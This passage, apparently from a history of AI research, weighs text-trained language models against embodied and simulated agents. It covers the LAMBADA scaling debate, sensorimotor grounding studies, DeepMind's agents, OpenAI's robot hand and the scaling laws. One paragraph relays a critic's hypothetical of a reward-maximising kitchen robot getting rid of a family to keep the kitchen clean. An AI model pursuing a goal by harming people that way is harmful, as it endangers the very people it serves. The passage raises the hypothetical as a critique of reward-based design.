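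Bisk and colleagues compared three later language models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, Nvidia's Megatron-LM had 8.3 billion and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion, but all three scored below 68%, within a few points of each other. In the April draft, they concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". The next month, OpenAI quoted that sentence in the GPT-3 paper, replied that the path was "still promising", and reported a score of 76.2% with 175 billion parameters. In the November version, Bisk and colleagues called the eight-point gain impressive but noted that it left 25% of the test unsolved. They wrote that further increases would bring further gains, "but the slope is quickly decreasing".

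### Does the slope decrease?

If a model with n₁ parameters scores s₁ and a larger one with n₂ parameters scores s₂, the gain for each tenfold increase in size is

(s₂ − s₁) / log₁₀(n₂ / n₁).

GPT-2 scored 63.24%. Turing-NLG scored 67.98%, according to *Bigger is better*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is a gain of 4.74 points for slightly more than ten times as many parameters, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase. GPT-3 scored 8.22 points higher than Turing-NLG with almost exactly ten times as many parameters, or 8.1 points per tenfold increase. The slope nearly doubled in the figures that Bisk and colleagues cited, so those figures do not support their conclusion that text training was levelling off.

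The figures are not comparable, though, because only GPT-2's score was raised by a filter. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could come next but could not end the sentence, so Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) barred it from answering with very common words, as they explained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Without this filter GPT-2 scored 52.66%. Neither Turing-NLG nor Megatron-LM used such a filter, according to Microsoft's announcement of *Turing-NLG*. With the unfiltered score, the gain from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG is 14.7 points per tenfold increase, so the gain of 8.1 from Turing-NLG to GPT-3 is a real slowdown. The first three models' scores looked close together partly because the filter raised the score of the smallest, GPT-2.

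Comparing models from different laboratories is risky because their training data and test set-ups differ. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Radford and colleagues, and *Megatron-LM* (2019) each report scores for several sizes of a single design, which allows a cleaner calculation.

| Models and test conditions | Parameters (billions) | LAMBADA accuracy | Points gained per tenfold increase |
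|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, common words barred | 0.117 to 0.345 | 46.0% to 55.5% | 20.2 |
| GPT-2, common words barred | 0.345 to 1.5 | 55.5% to 63.2% | 11.9 |
| Megatron, no filter | 0.355 to 2.5 | 45.2% to 61.7% | 19.5 |
| Megatron, no filter | 2.5 to 8.3 | 61.7% to 66.5% | 9.2 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 2.7 to 13 | 67.1% to 72.5% | 7.9 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 13 to 175 | 72.5% to 76.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3, fifteen examples | 2.7 to 13 | 78.1% to 81.3% | 4.7 |
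| GPT-3, fifteen examples | 13 to 175 | 81.3% to 86.4% | 4.5 |

When the model gets no examples, the slope falls within each design, and by more than half for GPT-3. Bisk and colleagues were therefore right about the shape of this curve, though the numbers they chose did not show it.

The last two rows count against their forecast. OpenAI also ran the test with fifteen solved examples in the prompt, laid out as fill-in-the-blank exercises. The largest model then scored 86.4%, and the gain per tenfold increase hardly changed. The examples could not have taught it much about the world, but they showed it that the answer had to be exactly one word that ends the sentence, which GPT-2 had often missed. Small models could not use this information, and the smallest scored about twenty points lower with examples than without. Part of what looked like a limit on reading ability was a failure to recognize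 what kind of answer the test required.

A score of 100% was also never a realistic target. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) cites an estimate that people get 86% on LAMBADA. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, about ten points below that estimate, and 86.4% with examples, which matched it. OpenAI's paper reported both scores in May 2020, and in November Bisk and colleagues used the lower one to say that a quarter of the test remained unsolved.

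The score of 86.4% should also be discounted somewhat. GPT-3's training data included the collection of novels from which the test passages came, and *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate that 57% of the test examples were in that data. OpenAI found that the score on passages that did not overlap was within half a point of the full result, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. One model in the 2021 paper went from 27.8% to 40.5% when the researchers replaced the official LAMBADA files with the version OpenAI had used, a larger difference than any between the three models in the plateau argument.

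Even a precisely measured slope would not have settled much. Scores on any test with a maximum level off as models approach it. And if accuracy rises by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in size, each further point takes a larger increase in size than the one before, so "diminishing returns" and "scaling works" can both describe the same curve. Radford and colleagues saw gains that grew with the logarithm of model size and called the path promising, while Bisk and colleagues, who mentioned computing cost in particular, saw returns running out. They disagreed about whether the next few points were worth the computing cost, which OpenAI's scaling laws, published in January 2020, could not settle.

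### What text conveys about smell, touch and movement

Even if the forecast of a plateau was wrong, text-only models could still lack something. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes one way to find out, which is to compare what a text-only model and a grounded system have learned about the same set of concepts. If no difference can be measured, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for those concepts. If there is a difference, data from people can show which system is closer to humans.

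Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had language models rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated on many scales. Some scales measure emotion or how easily a word calls up a mental image, and others measure how far people experience the thing through a particular sense or act on it with the body.

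They also looked at how the words relate to one another. Pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in looks and taste. For each kind of scale, the researchers checked whether words that people rated similarly were also rated similarly by the models. The match was best on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, worse on the senses, and worst on movement, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the team work. Bisk and colleagues would have expected that order, with Perception harder to get from text than word associations and Embodiment harder still.

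GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, matched people's ratings better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, which pictures do not show directly. This suggests that training on images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and a generally better model might give better ratings for reasons unrelated to sight.

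Some of the gap may also be easier to close than it looks. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's sensorimotor judgments. Ratings are not sensory input, so if a few of them are enough to improve the model's judgments of other words, text must already have taught it a good deal about how sensory words relate. Harnad hoped for something similar when he defined "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, use the study by Xu and colleagues to argue that language models can help distinguish what people learn through their senses from what they learn through language. They note that people learn some concepts from language alone.

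None of this bears directly on the claim that text training was levelling off. A model can have a poor sense of which muscles people use to kick a ball and still improve quickly at law or programming, where most of the relevant knowledge is already written down.

### What they got right

OpenAI agreed with much of this argument. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cites Bisk and colleagues in acknowledging that models like GPT-3 lack experience of video and physical interaction, and it warns that scaling pure text prediction "is likely to hit limits". To address this, it suggests learning from people's judgments, further training with reinforcement learning, and adding images.

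Developers went on to use all three, which supports Bisk and colleagues' claim that text would need supplementing. They were also right to start with vision, since good image-recognition tools were available to anyone in 2020 and robots were not. Training on people's ratings somewhat resembles their Social level, because the model learns from its effect on a person, although a rater who scores finished answers is far from being a partner in a shared task.

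But the supplements were added to very large models that had learned from text, and developers kept enlarging those models. None of the three remedies needs a body, so this part of the record supports Perception and perhaps Social, but does little to support Embodiment. "Experience Grounds Language" also made a claim that has held up less well, that neural networks were unlikely ever to come to reliably treat people, events and causes as real things without a built-in bias towards doing so. A model that can tell Julie from Amy as often as human readers can has learned something about people in a story, whatever one calls it.

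### Boxes, crates and Napoleon

Tamari, Shani and colleagues made a related proposal in *Language (Re)modelling* (2020), which cited the April draft of *Experience Grounds Language* and was presented at the same conference as Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. They started from a theory in cognitive science that people understand a sentence by simulating what it describes, and that they build abstract ideas out of bodily ones. For example, someone who speaks of having something "in mind" is treating the mind as a container.

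Tamari and colleagues tested question-answering systems on a short story about crates. The first crate holds two apples, and the second holds an apple and an orange. Someone moves the two apples into the second crate and then takes out all the apples, leaving one orange. Two systems of the time, one of them close to the best available, answered questions about the start of the story notably better than questions about the end. Another system was given a sentence about Napoleon, "the head of the French Army", attacking a Russian fort. It judged that this sentence very likely contradicted the statement that the army had moved towards the fort without entering it. Tamari and colleagues thought such systems lacked a way to work out the effects of actions, such as that a body usually moves with its head.

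They proposed a system that would turn each sentence into an action and run it on an internal model of the scene. At first, engineers would write the simulator by hand and the system would learn only to translate sentences into actions. Later it would learn the simulator too, and finally the store of background knowledge. They were more cautious than Bisk and colleagues about the need for a body, calling it an open question how much physical experience was required, and suggested starting with text adventure games.

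One story about fruit is thin evidence for the paper's claim of "inherent limitations". Leading language models now follow much longer chains of events, without anyone first having to write a simulator for them. This is stronger evidence against the roadmap's order than against the theory, because a network trained on text may have learned to do some simulation itself.

The outlook lasted for some time after GPT-3. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio spoke at the Santa Fe workshop that Millhouse and colleagues reported on. Its organisers were still asking whether networks that learn passively from large data sets, with no way to explore their surroundings, could realistically be expected to become robust and general.

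## DeepMind's plan to reach intelligence through simulated worlds

Demis Hassabis had doubts about learning from language a decade before GPT-3. He had programmed computer games and earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The company's business plan referred to "the mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses… that language is intelligence expressed". The phrase appears in UX Magazine's excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which quotes only that fragment of the plan. According to Mallaby, Hassabis saw language as a system of symbols that could not make a machine intelligent by itself. The machine would have to experience the world, either as a robot or by acting in something like a game.

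Hassabis told Mallaby that he used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but would probably not understand that a dropped glass smashes, and could not imagine what it feels like to pick one up. He was thinking of a neuroscience theory that nobody can perceive the world properly without acting in it.

People often write about broken glasses, so a program that learns from text has many chances to learn that glasses break. It is probably less likely to learn how a glass's weight feels in the hand, which fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that language models match people's ratings worst on movement. But a machine can know a great deal about glasses without knowing how they feel.

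DeepMind mostly chose games over robots. In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Hassabis explained that research in games is efficient and that a game usually comes with a score, so researchers don't have to work out what to reward.

### Learning the word "saxophone"

Hermann, Hill and colleagues, including Hassabis, wrote in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) that a machine's understanding of language "must be grounded and embodied". They tried to teach words to an agent that began with almost no knowledge.

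In their simplest experiment, the agent starts each episode in a room, at an equal distance from two objects, such as a hammer and a saxophone. At every step it receives an 84 by 84 pixel colour image of what is in front of it and one written word, in this case "saxophone". It then picks a movement. It earns a reward of 1 for walking over to the saxophone and selecting it, and −1 for selecting the hammer. The episode also ends if the agent has selected nothing after 300 steps, and the next one begins with new objects and a new word. The 59 words in the experiment named shapes, colours and patterns, or made comparisons such as "larger" and "darker".

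Nobody told the agent that the word was related to the image or that the image showed objects. With only rewards to learn from, it had learned nothing after millions of episodes.

Hermann and colleagues fixed this by training the agent on additional tasks at the same time. It had to predict the next image from the current image and the movement it had just chosen. It also had to guess the words of the instruction from what it was looking at. With these two tasks, and two more that made better use of past rewards, the agent learned the vocabulary.

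Turing's point about rewards explains why this helped. One episode gives the agent a single number as its reward, while each image contains 21,168 colour values (84 × 84 pixels in three colours), and the agent can check its predictions against all of them. So DeepMind's agent learned its first words only after the researchers gave it a prediction task similar to a language model's. A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that the agent was predicting the results of its own movements, which no text-only model does.

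Once the agent could learn at all, it generalised well. After training on about 90% of the possible colour-shape pairs, it could follow instructions that used the remaining pairs. It applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, and "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less reliably. An agent that already knew twenty words for shapes learned new ones faster than an agent that knew two. But to learn to fetch an object from a particular room, the agent needed four lessons of increasing difficulty. These results were impressive for 2017, but the agent was still far from being able to hold a conversation.

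### Copying people in a playroom

Three years later, another DeepMind team had its agents copy people first instead of starting from reward. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) wanted agents that could follow spoken-style requests and answer questions, and no program can check whether an agent has done that well. A person could judge it, but an untrained agent almost never succeeds. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the person has to watch about a thousand attempts before there is a success to reward.

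DeepMind researchers built the Playroom, a simulated set of L-shaped rooms with toys and furniture, and put two people in it at a time. One received a prompt, such as to ask the other player to bring an object. That person looked around and typed a specific request, and the other carried it out. The team recorded 610,608 of these episodes, each at most two minutes long.

The agent saw the room at a resolution of 96 by 72 pixels, acted fifteen times a second, and had a vocabulary of about 550 words. It learned mainly by predicting what a person would do next, which is again close to how a language model learns. A second network learned to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent, and the agent earned a reward when its behaviour looked human. The team also trained the agent on side tasks, such as judging whether an instruction matched what was on the screen.

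When people gave this agent requests live, it succeeded 59% of the time, while pairs of people succeeded more than 90% of the time. In a test with recorded requests, an agent that only copied people succeeded 20% of the time, and the full method raised this to 57%. The researchers also removed the roughly 23,000 training episodes that contained an orange duck, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. The resulting agent could lift an orange duck on request almost as well as one that had seen them in training.

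The result most relevant to the rivalry with text was that each doubling of the number of training episodes improved the agent by about the same amount, at least in scripted tests. Bisk and colleagues had concluded from a similar curve for language models that returns were running out. Abramson and colleagues said their own curve gave them confidence that more data would keep improving the agents.

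DeepMind's researchers may well have been right, but someone would have had to produce the data. They noted that embodied agents had no equivalent of the huge public collections of text. The 320,144 different requests in their recordings averaged 7.5 words, or about 2.4 million words in total. Hassabis later put the number of words on the internet at fourteen trillion, roughly six million times as many. Language labs could download more text until it ran out, but to get more data DeepMind had to pay people to play with toys in a simulated world.

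DeepMind continued this work for years. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) extended it to a simulated house with several rooms, and *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) extended it to commercial video games, including Goat Simulator 3.

### Games that a computer makes up

Another way around the shortage of data is to have a computer generate it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a system that generates small 3D worlds and games to play in them. A world has floors, ramps and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Up to three players each have a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A goal can also depend on an opponent. In hide and seek, for example, one player's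 goal is to see the other, and the other's is not to be seen.

A match lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent earns 1 for every step in which its goal is met and 0 otherwise. It receives its own view and its own goal, but not the reward, so it must judge for itself during play whether it has succeeded. A grid of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts, and about 200 basic relations, such as "near" or "holding" applied to particular objects, can be combined into more than 10^37 two-player games.

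Reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of these games did not produce a generally capable agent. Training succeeded when the system kept choosing new games to suit the agents' current abilities and each generation of agents learned from the one before. The final agent earned some reward on every test level that a person could solve. It could play capture the flag, which was not in its training, and when it had no ready way to meet a goal, it moved objects around until the goal was met. After another half hour of training, it improved sharply on new tasks, including some that an agent starting from scratch could not learn.

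Scoring some reward is a low bar, because the agent only has to meet the goal for a single step. XLand is also narrower than the figure of 10^37 games suggests. The games all rearrange the same few kinds of object, and the goals are logical formulas, so the agent learned no English. It also couldn't have learned that a dropped glass smashes, because XLand has no glass. A simulated world contains only what its designers put into it, whereas text can cover anything people have thought worth writing down. Hassabis's own example is therefore a better argument for learning from Wikipedia than from most of the worlds his laboratory built.

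### "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton gave this research a theory in their paper "Reward is Enough". They proposed that an agent that learns to maximize reward in a rich environment will develop all the abilities people associate with intelligence. An animal has to forage, fight and flee to eat and reproduce. They argued that an artificial agent with sufficiently varied experience would likewise need so many abilities that reward "should therefore be enough to yield an artificial general intelligence" (quoted in TechTalks, *DeepMind scientists*, 2021).

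"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness. It would need to see which utensils are dirty, remember where they go and move them without dropping them. It would also need language to predict future mess from what people say, and social skill to persuade young children to make less of it. On this view, language is one more way of acting on the world to get reward. The business plan had rejected the idea that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of language, and the paper proposed the pursuit of reward as its basis instead.

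Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replied that the robot might keep the kitchen permanently clean by getting rid of the utensils, the children and their parents. Its designer would have to add rules against this, and more rules for changes such as the family buying a parakeet, so some of the intelligence would come from the designer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the robot, but a weaker objection to the claim about where intelligence comes from, because a robot that could remove a whole family would also need to see, plan and remember.

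*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objected to another part of the theory, that the reward is a single number. Silver and his co-authors thought one number could represent a weighted mixture of goals. Glukhov also doubted this, because a kitchen robot short of time has to choose between clean floors and clean glasses, and somebody has to tell it how to choose.

The kitchen argument is that a robot which maximised cleanliness would have to understand speech. That could be true even if the robot needed a million years of training, but for a laboratory deciding what to work on, the time needed matters more. Hermann and colleagues had already found that reward alone could not teach an agent the word "saxophone" in millions of episodes, even in a room with only two objects. DeepMind's own experiments therefore gave little reason to expect reward to be the quick way to language, whatever it might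 achieve in the end.

### Language as one part of a larger system

James McClelland and Felix Hill, who both had posts at DeepMind, took a more moderate view. In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019), they and three colleagues proposed keeping language models as part of a larger system. They revised the paper in July 2020 to take account of GPT-3, which they called impressive, but warned that gains from still more text "may be diminishing".

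They argued that people understand situations, using words as clues to them. Someone who reads that John spread jam on some bread, and that the knife had been dipped in poison, realises that John may die if he eats the bread, although the text doesn't mention eating or death. A silent film could tell the same story, so the understanding can't consist only of relations between words.

McClelland and colleagues sketched a system, modelled loosely on the brain, that would take in pictures and their descriptions together. One part would handle objects and another language, and each would use the other to fill in missing information. A third would keep track of the story so far. A separate memory, in the role of the hippocampus, would store single experiences, because GPT-3 retained nothing from a text once it passed out of its context window. Sound, touch and the system's own actions would be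 added later.

Their best evidence for adding action was an experiment with another simulated agent, which had learned to lift twenty objects but to put only ten of them in particular places. When told to put the other ten in those places, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Systems given only still images, or a top-down view of a flat grid, did much worse on new instructions. This suggests that moving around and seeing the results helps a network recombine what it has learned. But the experiment involved only a few dozen objects, and it doesn't show how such an agent would compare with a network trained on most of the internet.

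McClelland and colleagues' sketch was a better guide than "Reward is Enough" to what developers would build. Leading models now take in images and text together and relate them by the method they proposed, in which each element draws information from the others that are relevant to it. But they expected abstract language to build on an understanding of concrete situations, and text-only models learned to write working computer programs without that foundation.

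### What Hassabis says he got wrong

DeepMind published its first very large language model, Gopher, in December 2021, nineteen months after GPT-3 appeared. Gopher was the larger model, with 280 billion parameters. That month, other DeepMind researchers published their work on the agents in the simulated house. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and that December the combined Google DeepMind announced Gemini, which was trained on images, audio and video as well as text.

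Hassabis told Mallaby that two misjudgements explained the delay. The first was about language, which he now thinks is "more inherently grounded than we thought", partly because companies hire people to rate what the models write. The raters have lived in the world, so the models learn from them how words relate to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière made a similar argument about ratings, but ratings can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 did well on PIQA's questions about everyday physical tasks without being trained on them. Hassabis's second suggestion to Patel fits GPT-3 better. He said that a system trained on nearly all existing text might get more grounding from it than linguists had supposed.

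Hassabis also misjudged how varied human life is. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour would take about 10^50 bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at about ten trillion, or 10^13, because the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of them. He said he would have expected a model trained on those words to be "pathetic".

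Hassabis's reasoning is loose, because it compares bits with words and treats the amount of text a model needs as a measure of how much there is to know. Language models may do well on fourteen trillion words because people are less varied than he thought, or because the models generalise better than he thought. He may have been more wrong about the models than about people. The octopus argument may also have underrated the models' ability to generalise.

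Hassabis was also speaking with hindsight, since he talked to Mallaby after ChatGPT had come out. The work DeepMind published at the time supports his account only in part. It does show the first misjudgement. Hermann and colleagues said in 2017 that understanding had to be embodied, and McClelland and colleagues said in 2020 that current models wrongly treated language as if it could stand alone. But the estimate of 10^50 appears in none of the papers described here.

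The researchers who built the agents did not all dismiss text either. Abramson and colleagues wrote in 2020 of "dramatic progress" in language and "sometimes astonishing models". But they said that bigger models and more data might not be a complete recipe for general intelligence, and that text did not serve their goal of combining perception, movement and language. These are reasons to work on something else, not a forecast that language models would fail, and someone could hold them today.

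Mallaby's book also suggests a third misjudgement, which has little to do with language. A review on the forum LessWrong quotes him as saying that Hassabis and his colleagues "disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering-led", and concludes that DeepMind underestimated the scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. A laboratory that saw itself as doing science might have been slow to spend money on making one program larger, even if it had believed that text was well grounded. It's hard to tell from outside how much each of these misjudgements mattered, since the theory about grounding and the distaste for brute force both discouraged building larger language models.

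### World models

Hassabis has kept part of the original plan. He told Patel that large models are necessary for general intelligence but probably not sufficient, and that they need to become more reliable world models. A world model lets a system predict internally how its surroundings will change, so it can try out an action before taking it. Large models would also need a way to plan, like the search that DeepMind's game-playing programs use to look ahead.

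Patel asked whether general intelligence could come from reinforcement learning alone. Hassabis saw no theoretical reason why not, and said that some people at Google DeepMind were working on it. But he thought starting from a model already trained on what people have put on the web was by far the quickest way, and that it made no sense not to. He thus allowed that "Reward is Enough" could be right in theory, but abandoned it as a plan. He still expected simulations to be useful, because an agent in a simulation can learn what its own actions do.

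By 2026 Hassabis had gone further, saying in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation with James Manyika, that there was "no doubt" that models of this kind would be the backbone of any future general intelligence. He considered it an open question whether making them larger would be enough, and said he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed. He also said that Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, had learned how liquids flow and how glass reflects light "just by watching a few billion videos".

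Veo 3 learned some physics without ever acting on anything, which is some evidence against the theory behind the thought experiment about the glass. Google DeepMind now builds robots on top of Gemini, but when Manyika asked Hassabis what today's systems lack for doing science, he named creativity and consistency and did not mention a body.

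## OpenAI's robot hand and its language models, 2016 to 2021

OpenAI, founded in San Francisco at the end of 2015, worked on a physical robot and on language models in the same years. The two projects shared computers and some staff. Mateusz Litwin, for example, co-wrote both the robot hand paper and the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI's record is therefore the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two approaches, although nobody kept the budgets or the aims equal.

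### The plan for a household robot

In June 2016 Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published OpenAI's technical goals. Besides a way to measure progress, OpenAI (2016) listed three projects. The first was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. The second was to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words and ask questions if the description was ambiguous. The third was to build a single agent that could play many different games. Even the language project was about an agent that carries out tasks, and nothing on the list resembles a program that reads the web and predicts the next word.

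The four founders wrote that no promising algorithms existed for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document, and that they expected to develop new ones. They were partly right that new ones were needed. Google published the transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models, a year later, but those models were trained to predict the next word, which was an old idea.

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software that let an agent use games, websites and other programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Universe did not lead to a general agent, and OpenAI's big success with games was in a single one, Dota 2. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who led the robotics team, discussed the Dota project on the Gradient Dissent podcast, in *What could make AI conscious?* (2021). He recalled people saying that the reinforcement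 learning of the time had no chance at Dota, and said he was surprised that existing methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale. If he remembered correctly, OpenAI learned about scale both from text and from agents that act.

### Thirteen thousand years with one cube

The robotics team set out in May 2017 to make a human-like robot hand solve a Rubik's cube. The team solved the cube in simulation within two months, but a year later the real hand could still only turn a plain block, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019). It did not solve the cube until October 2019.

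An existing program worked out which moves would solve the cube. The hand had to carry them out by rotating the top face a quarter turn or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) explain that they trained in simulation because data from a physical robot is hard and expensive to collect. But a network trained in one simulated world learns its quirks. When they trained a vision network on images that never varied in lighting, colour or camera angle, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality.

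OpenAI's solution was to vary the simulation and have a program control by how much. Training begins in one simulated world, set to values measured on the real hand, with a cube 5.7 centimetres wide. The network earns 5 points for each completed move, loses 20 for dropping the cube, and gets a small reward for bringing the cube closer to where it should be. Every so often, the program fixes one property, such as the cube's width, at a limit of its current range, lets the other properties vary at random within theirs, and measures the average number of moves the network completes. If the average is high, the program moves that limit outwards, allowing slightly wider cubes, for example. If the average is low, it moves the limit back in. It does the same for weight, friction, gravity and many other properties, so the worlds become more varied only as the network gets better at handling them.

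By the end of training, the simulated cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres wide and from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60% to about 140% of its real strength. If a network can handle all these variations, the real hand is just one more for it to handle.

No single way of moving suits all of these worlds, so the network has to infer which kind it is in. It does this using its memory, since its parameters don't change after training. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about four seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory halfway through, it slowed down and then recovered. They could also predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with more than 80% accuracy.

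Training the network took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. The network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice, compared with about 40,000 years for the Dota agents.

### What the hand could do

The team tested each network ten times on the real hand. They started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full scramble needed 43 successful moves (26 quarter turns and 17 flips), and the first half needed 22.

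| How the control network trained | Source of the faces' angles | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, ranges set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Two weeks, ranges widened automatically | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Months, ranges widened automatically | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Months, with the widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
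| The same network as in the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI announced that the hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. These figures come from six and two successes in ten trials, and six in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. They also depended on a special cube with internal sensors that reported the angle of each face. With an almost ordinary cube and only cameras, the hand managed half a scramble twice and never a full one. The announcement did not include those lower figures.

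*Cube Controversy*, a news item on the reaction, reports both acclaim and criticism, and mentions that the hand relied on an existing formula for the moves. That is a weak objection, because Akkaya and colleagues had said that the problem was sensing and control, and any laptop can work out the moves. The sensors in the cube matter more, because the dishes a household robot handles will not contain them.

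Still, the hand got much better with more training and more variation, so scaling worked for the robot too, but it only improved the hand's skill with one object.

### Why OpenAI closed the robotics team

Zaremba said on the podcast in June 2021 that he had disbanded the robotics team. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* spread the news in July. According to a spokesperson's statement reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), the decision was made in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper.

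Zaremba gave a lack of suitable data as the reason. He said the team had started out believing it could go very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. He had since come to think that pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of existing data, gives "100X cheaper IQ points". Language models could pre-train on text, but his robots had no comparable data. He thought pre-training on a great deal of video might work instead, but video needed far more computing power than text, and the large model required might be too slow to control a robot in real time. He preferred fields with only one or two such problems.

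Zaremba told Gradient Dissent that he still believed quite strongly in the team's approach, and that he would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. But he concluded that a robot was an expensive way for a laboratory to pursue general intelligence. This was a judgement against the priority claim from someone who had spent years acting on it. It has no bearing on whether text can teach meaning.

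The spokesperson gave a slightly different reason, saying that reinforcement learning from human feedback was producing faster progress than robotics. OpenAI dropped the robot but kept using reinforcement learning. It had trained the hand with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, and in 2022 it used the same algorithm to train language models on people's ratings.

Bob McGrew, who also co-wrote the Rubik's cube paper, recalled teaching a robot to play checkers in 2016 as "very fun and super cool", but very far from anything one could sell, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. When OpenAI announced the hand, Irpan (2019) called robot hardware "terrible to work with", and the team had to redesign parts of the hand because its tendons kept wearing out.

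OpenAI started hiring for a new robotics team about four years after closing the first one, The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* reported. In May 2026 Altman announced a robotics division under Aditya Ramesh, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. The division's robots will first assist skilled workers. Its long-term aim, quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, is "everyone having a personal robot", a more ambitious version of the 2016 goal.

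### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters and needed further training on labelled examples, usually thousands, for each new task. In 2019, the researchers tested GPT-2 without this step. They described the task in the prompt, or hinted at it, and let the model continue the text. The results were mostly poor. GPT-2 got 4% right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google.

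GPT-3 had much the same design but more than a hundred times as many parameters. It got 14.6% of those questions right without examples and 29.9% with solved examples in the prompt. A far smaller model with extra training for the task did better, at 36.6%. But on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% without looking anything up, while the best system that could look up answers scored 68%. GPT-3 did badly at judging whether one sentence implies another.

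GPT-3 can adapt to examples in a prompt without any change to its parameters, and the adaptation does not last beyond that prompt. OpenAI's researchers had seen something similar in the robot hand seven months earlier, and they described both as meta-learning, or learning to learn. In both cases, the training was so varied that a network did best by adapting to each new situation as it ran. The hand could adapt to a larger or heavier cube because its designers had varied the cube's size and weight in simulation. In simulation it also adjusted partly to a disabled joint, which was not among the variations in its training. GPT-3 could adapt to translation, three-digit arithmetic or unscrambling words because people write about all sorts of things, so nobody had to design the variety in its training text.

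### The scaling laws

OpenAI's evidence that a much larger model would be worth its cost came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in January 2020. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each model they measured the *loss*, the average penalty per token on text the model had not seen, calculated as in the example of the kettle and the pot of tea.

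When a model has more than enough text to learn from, its loss L depends on its number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 16% (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84), whatever the size of the first model. For 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30, the same as for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 10%. With 15 billion parameters the loss is 1.93, equivalent to a probability of about 14%, and with 150 billion it is 1.62, or about 20%.

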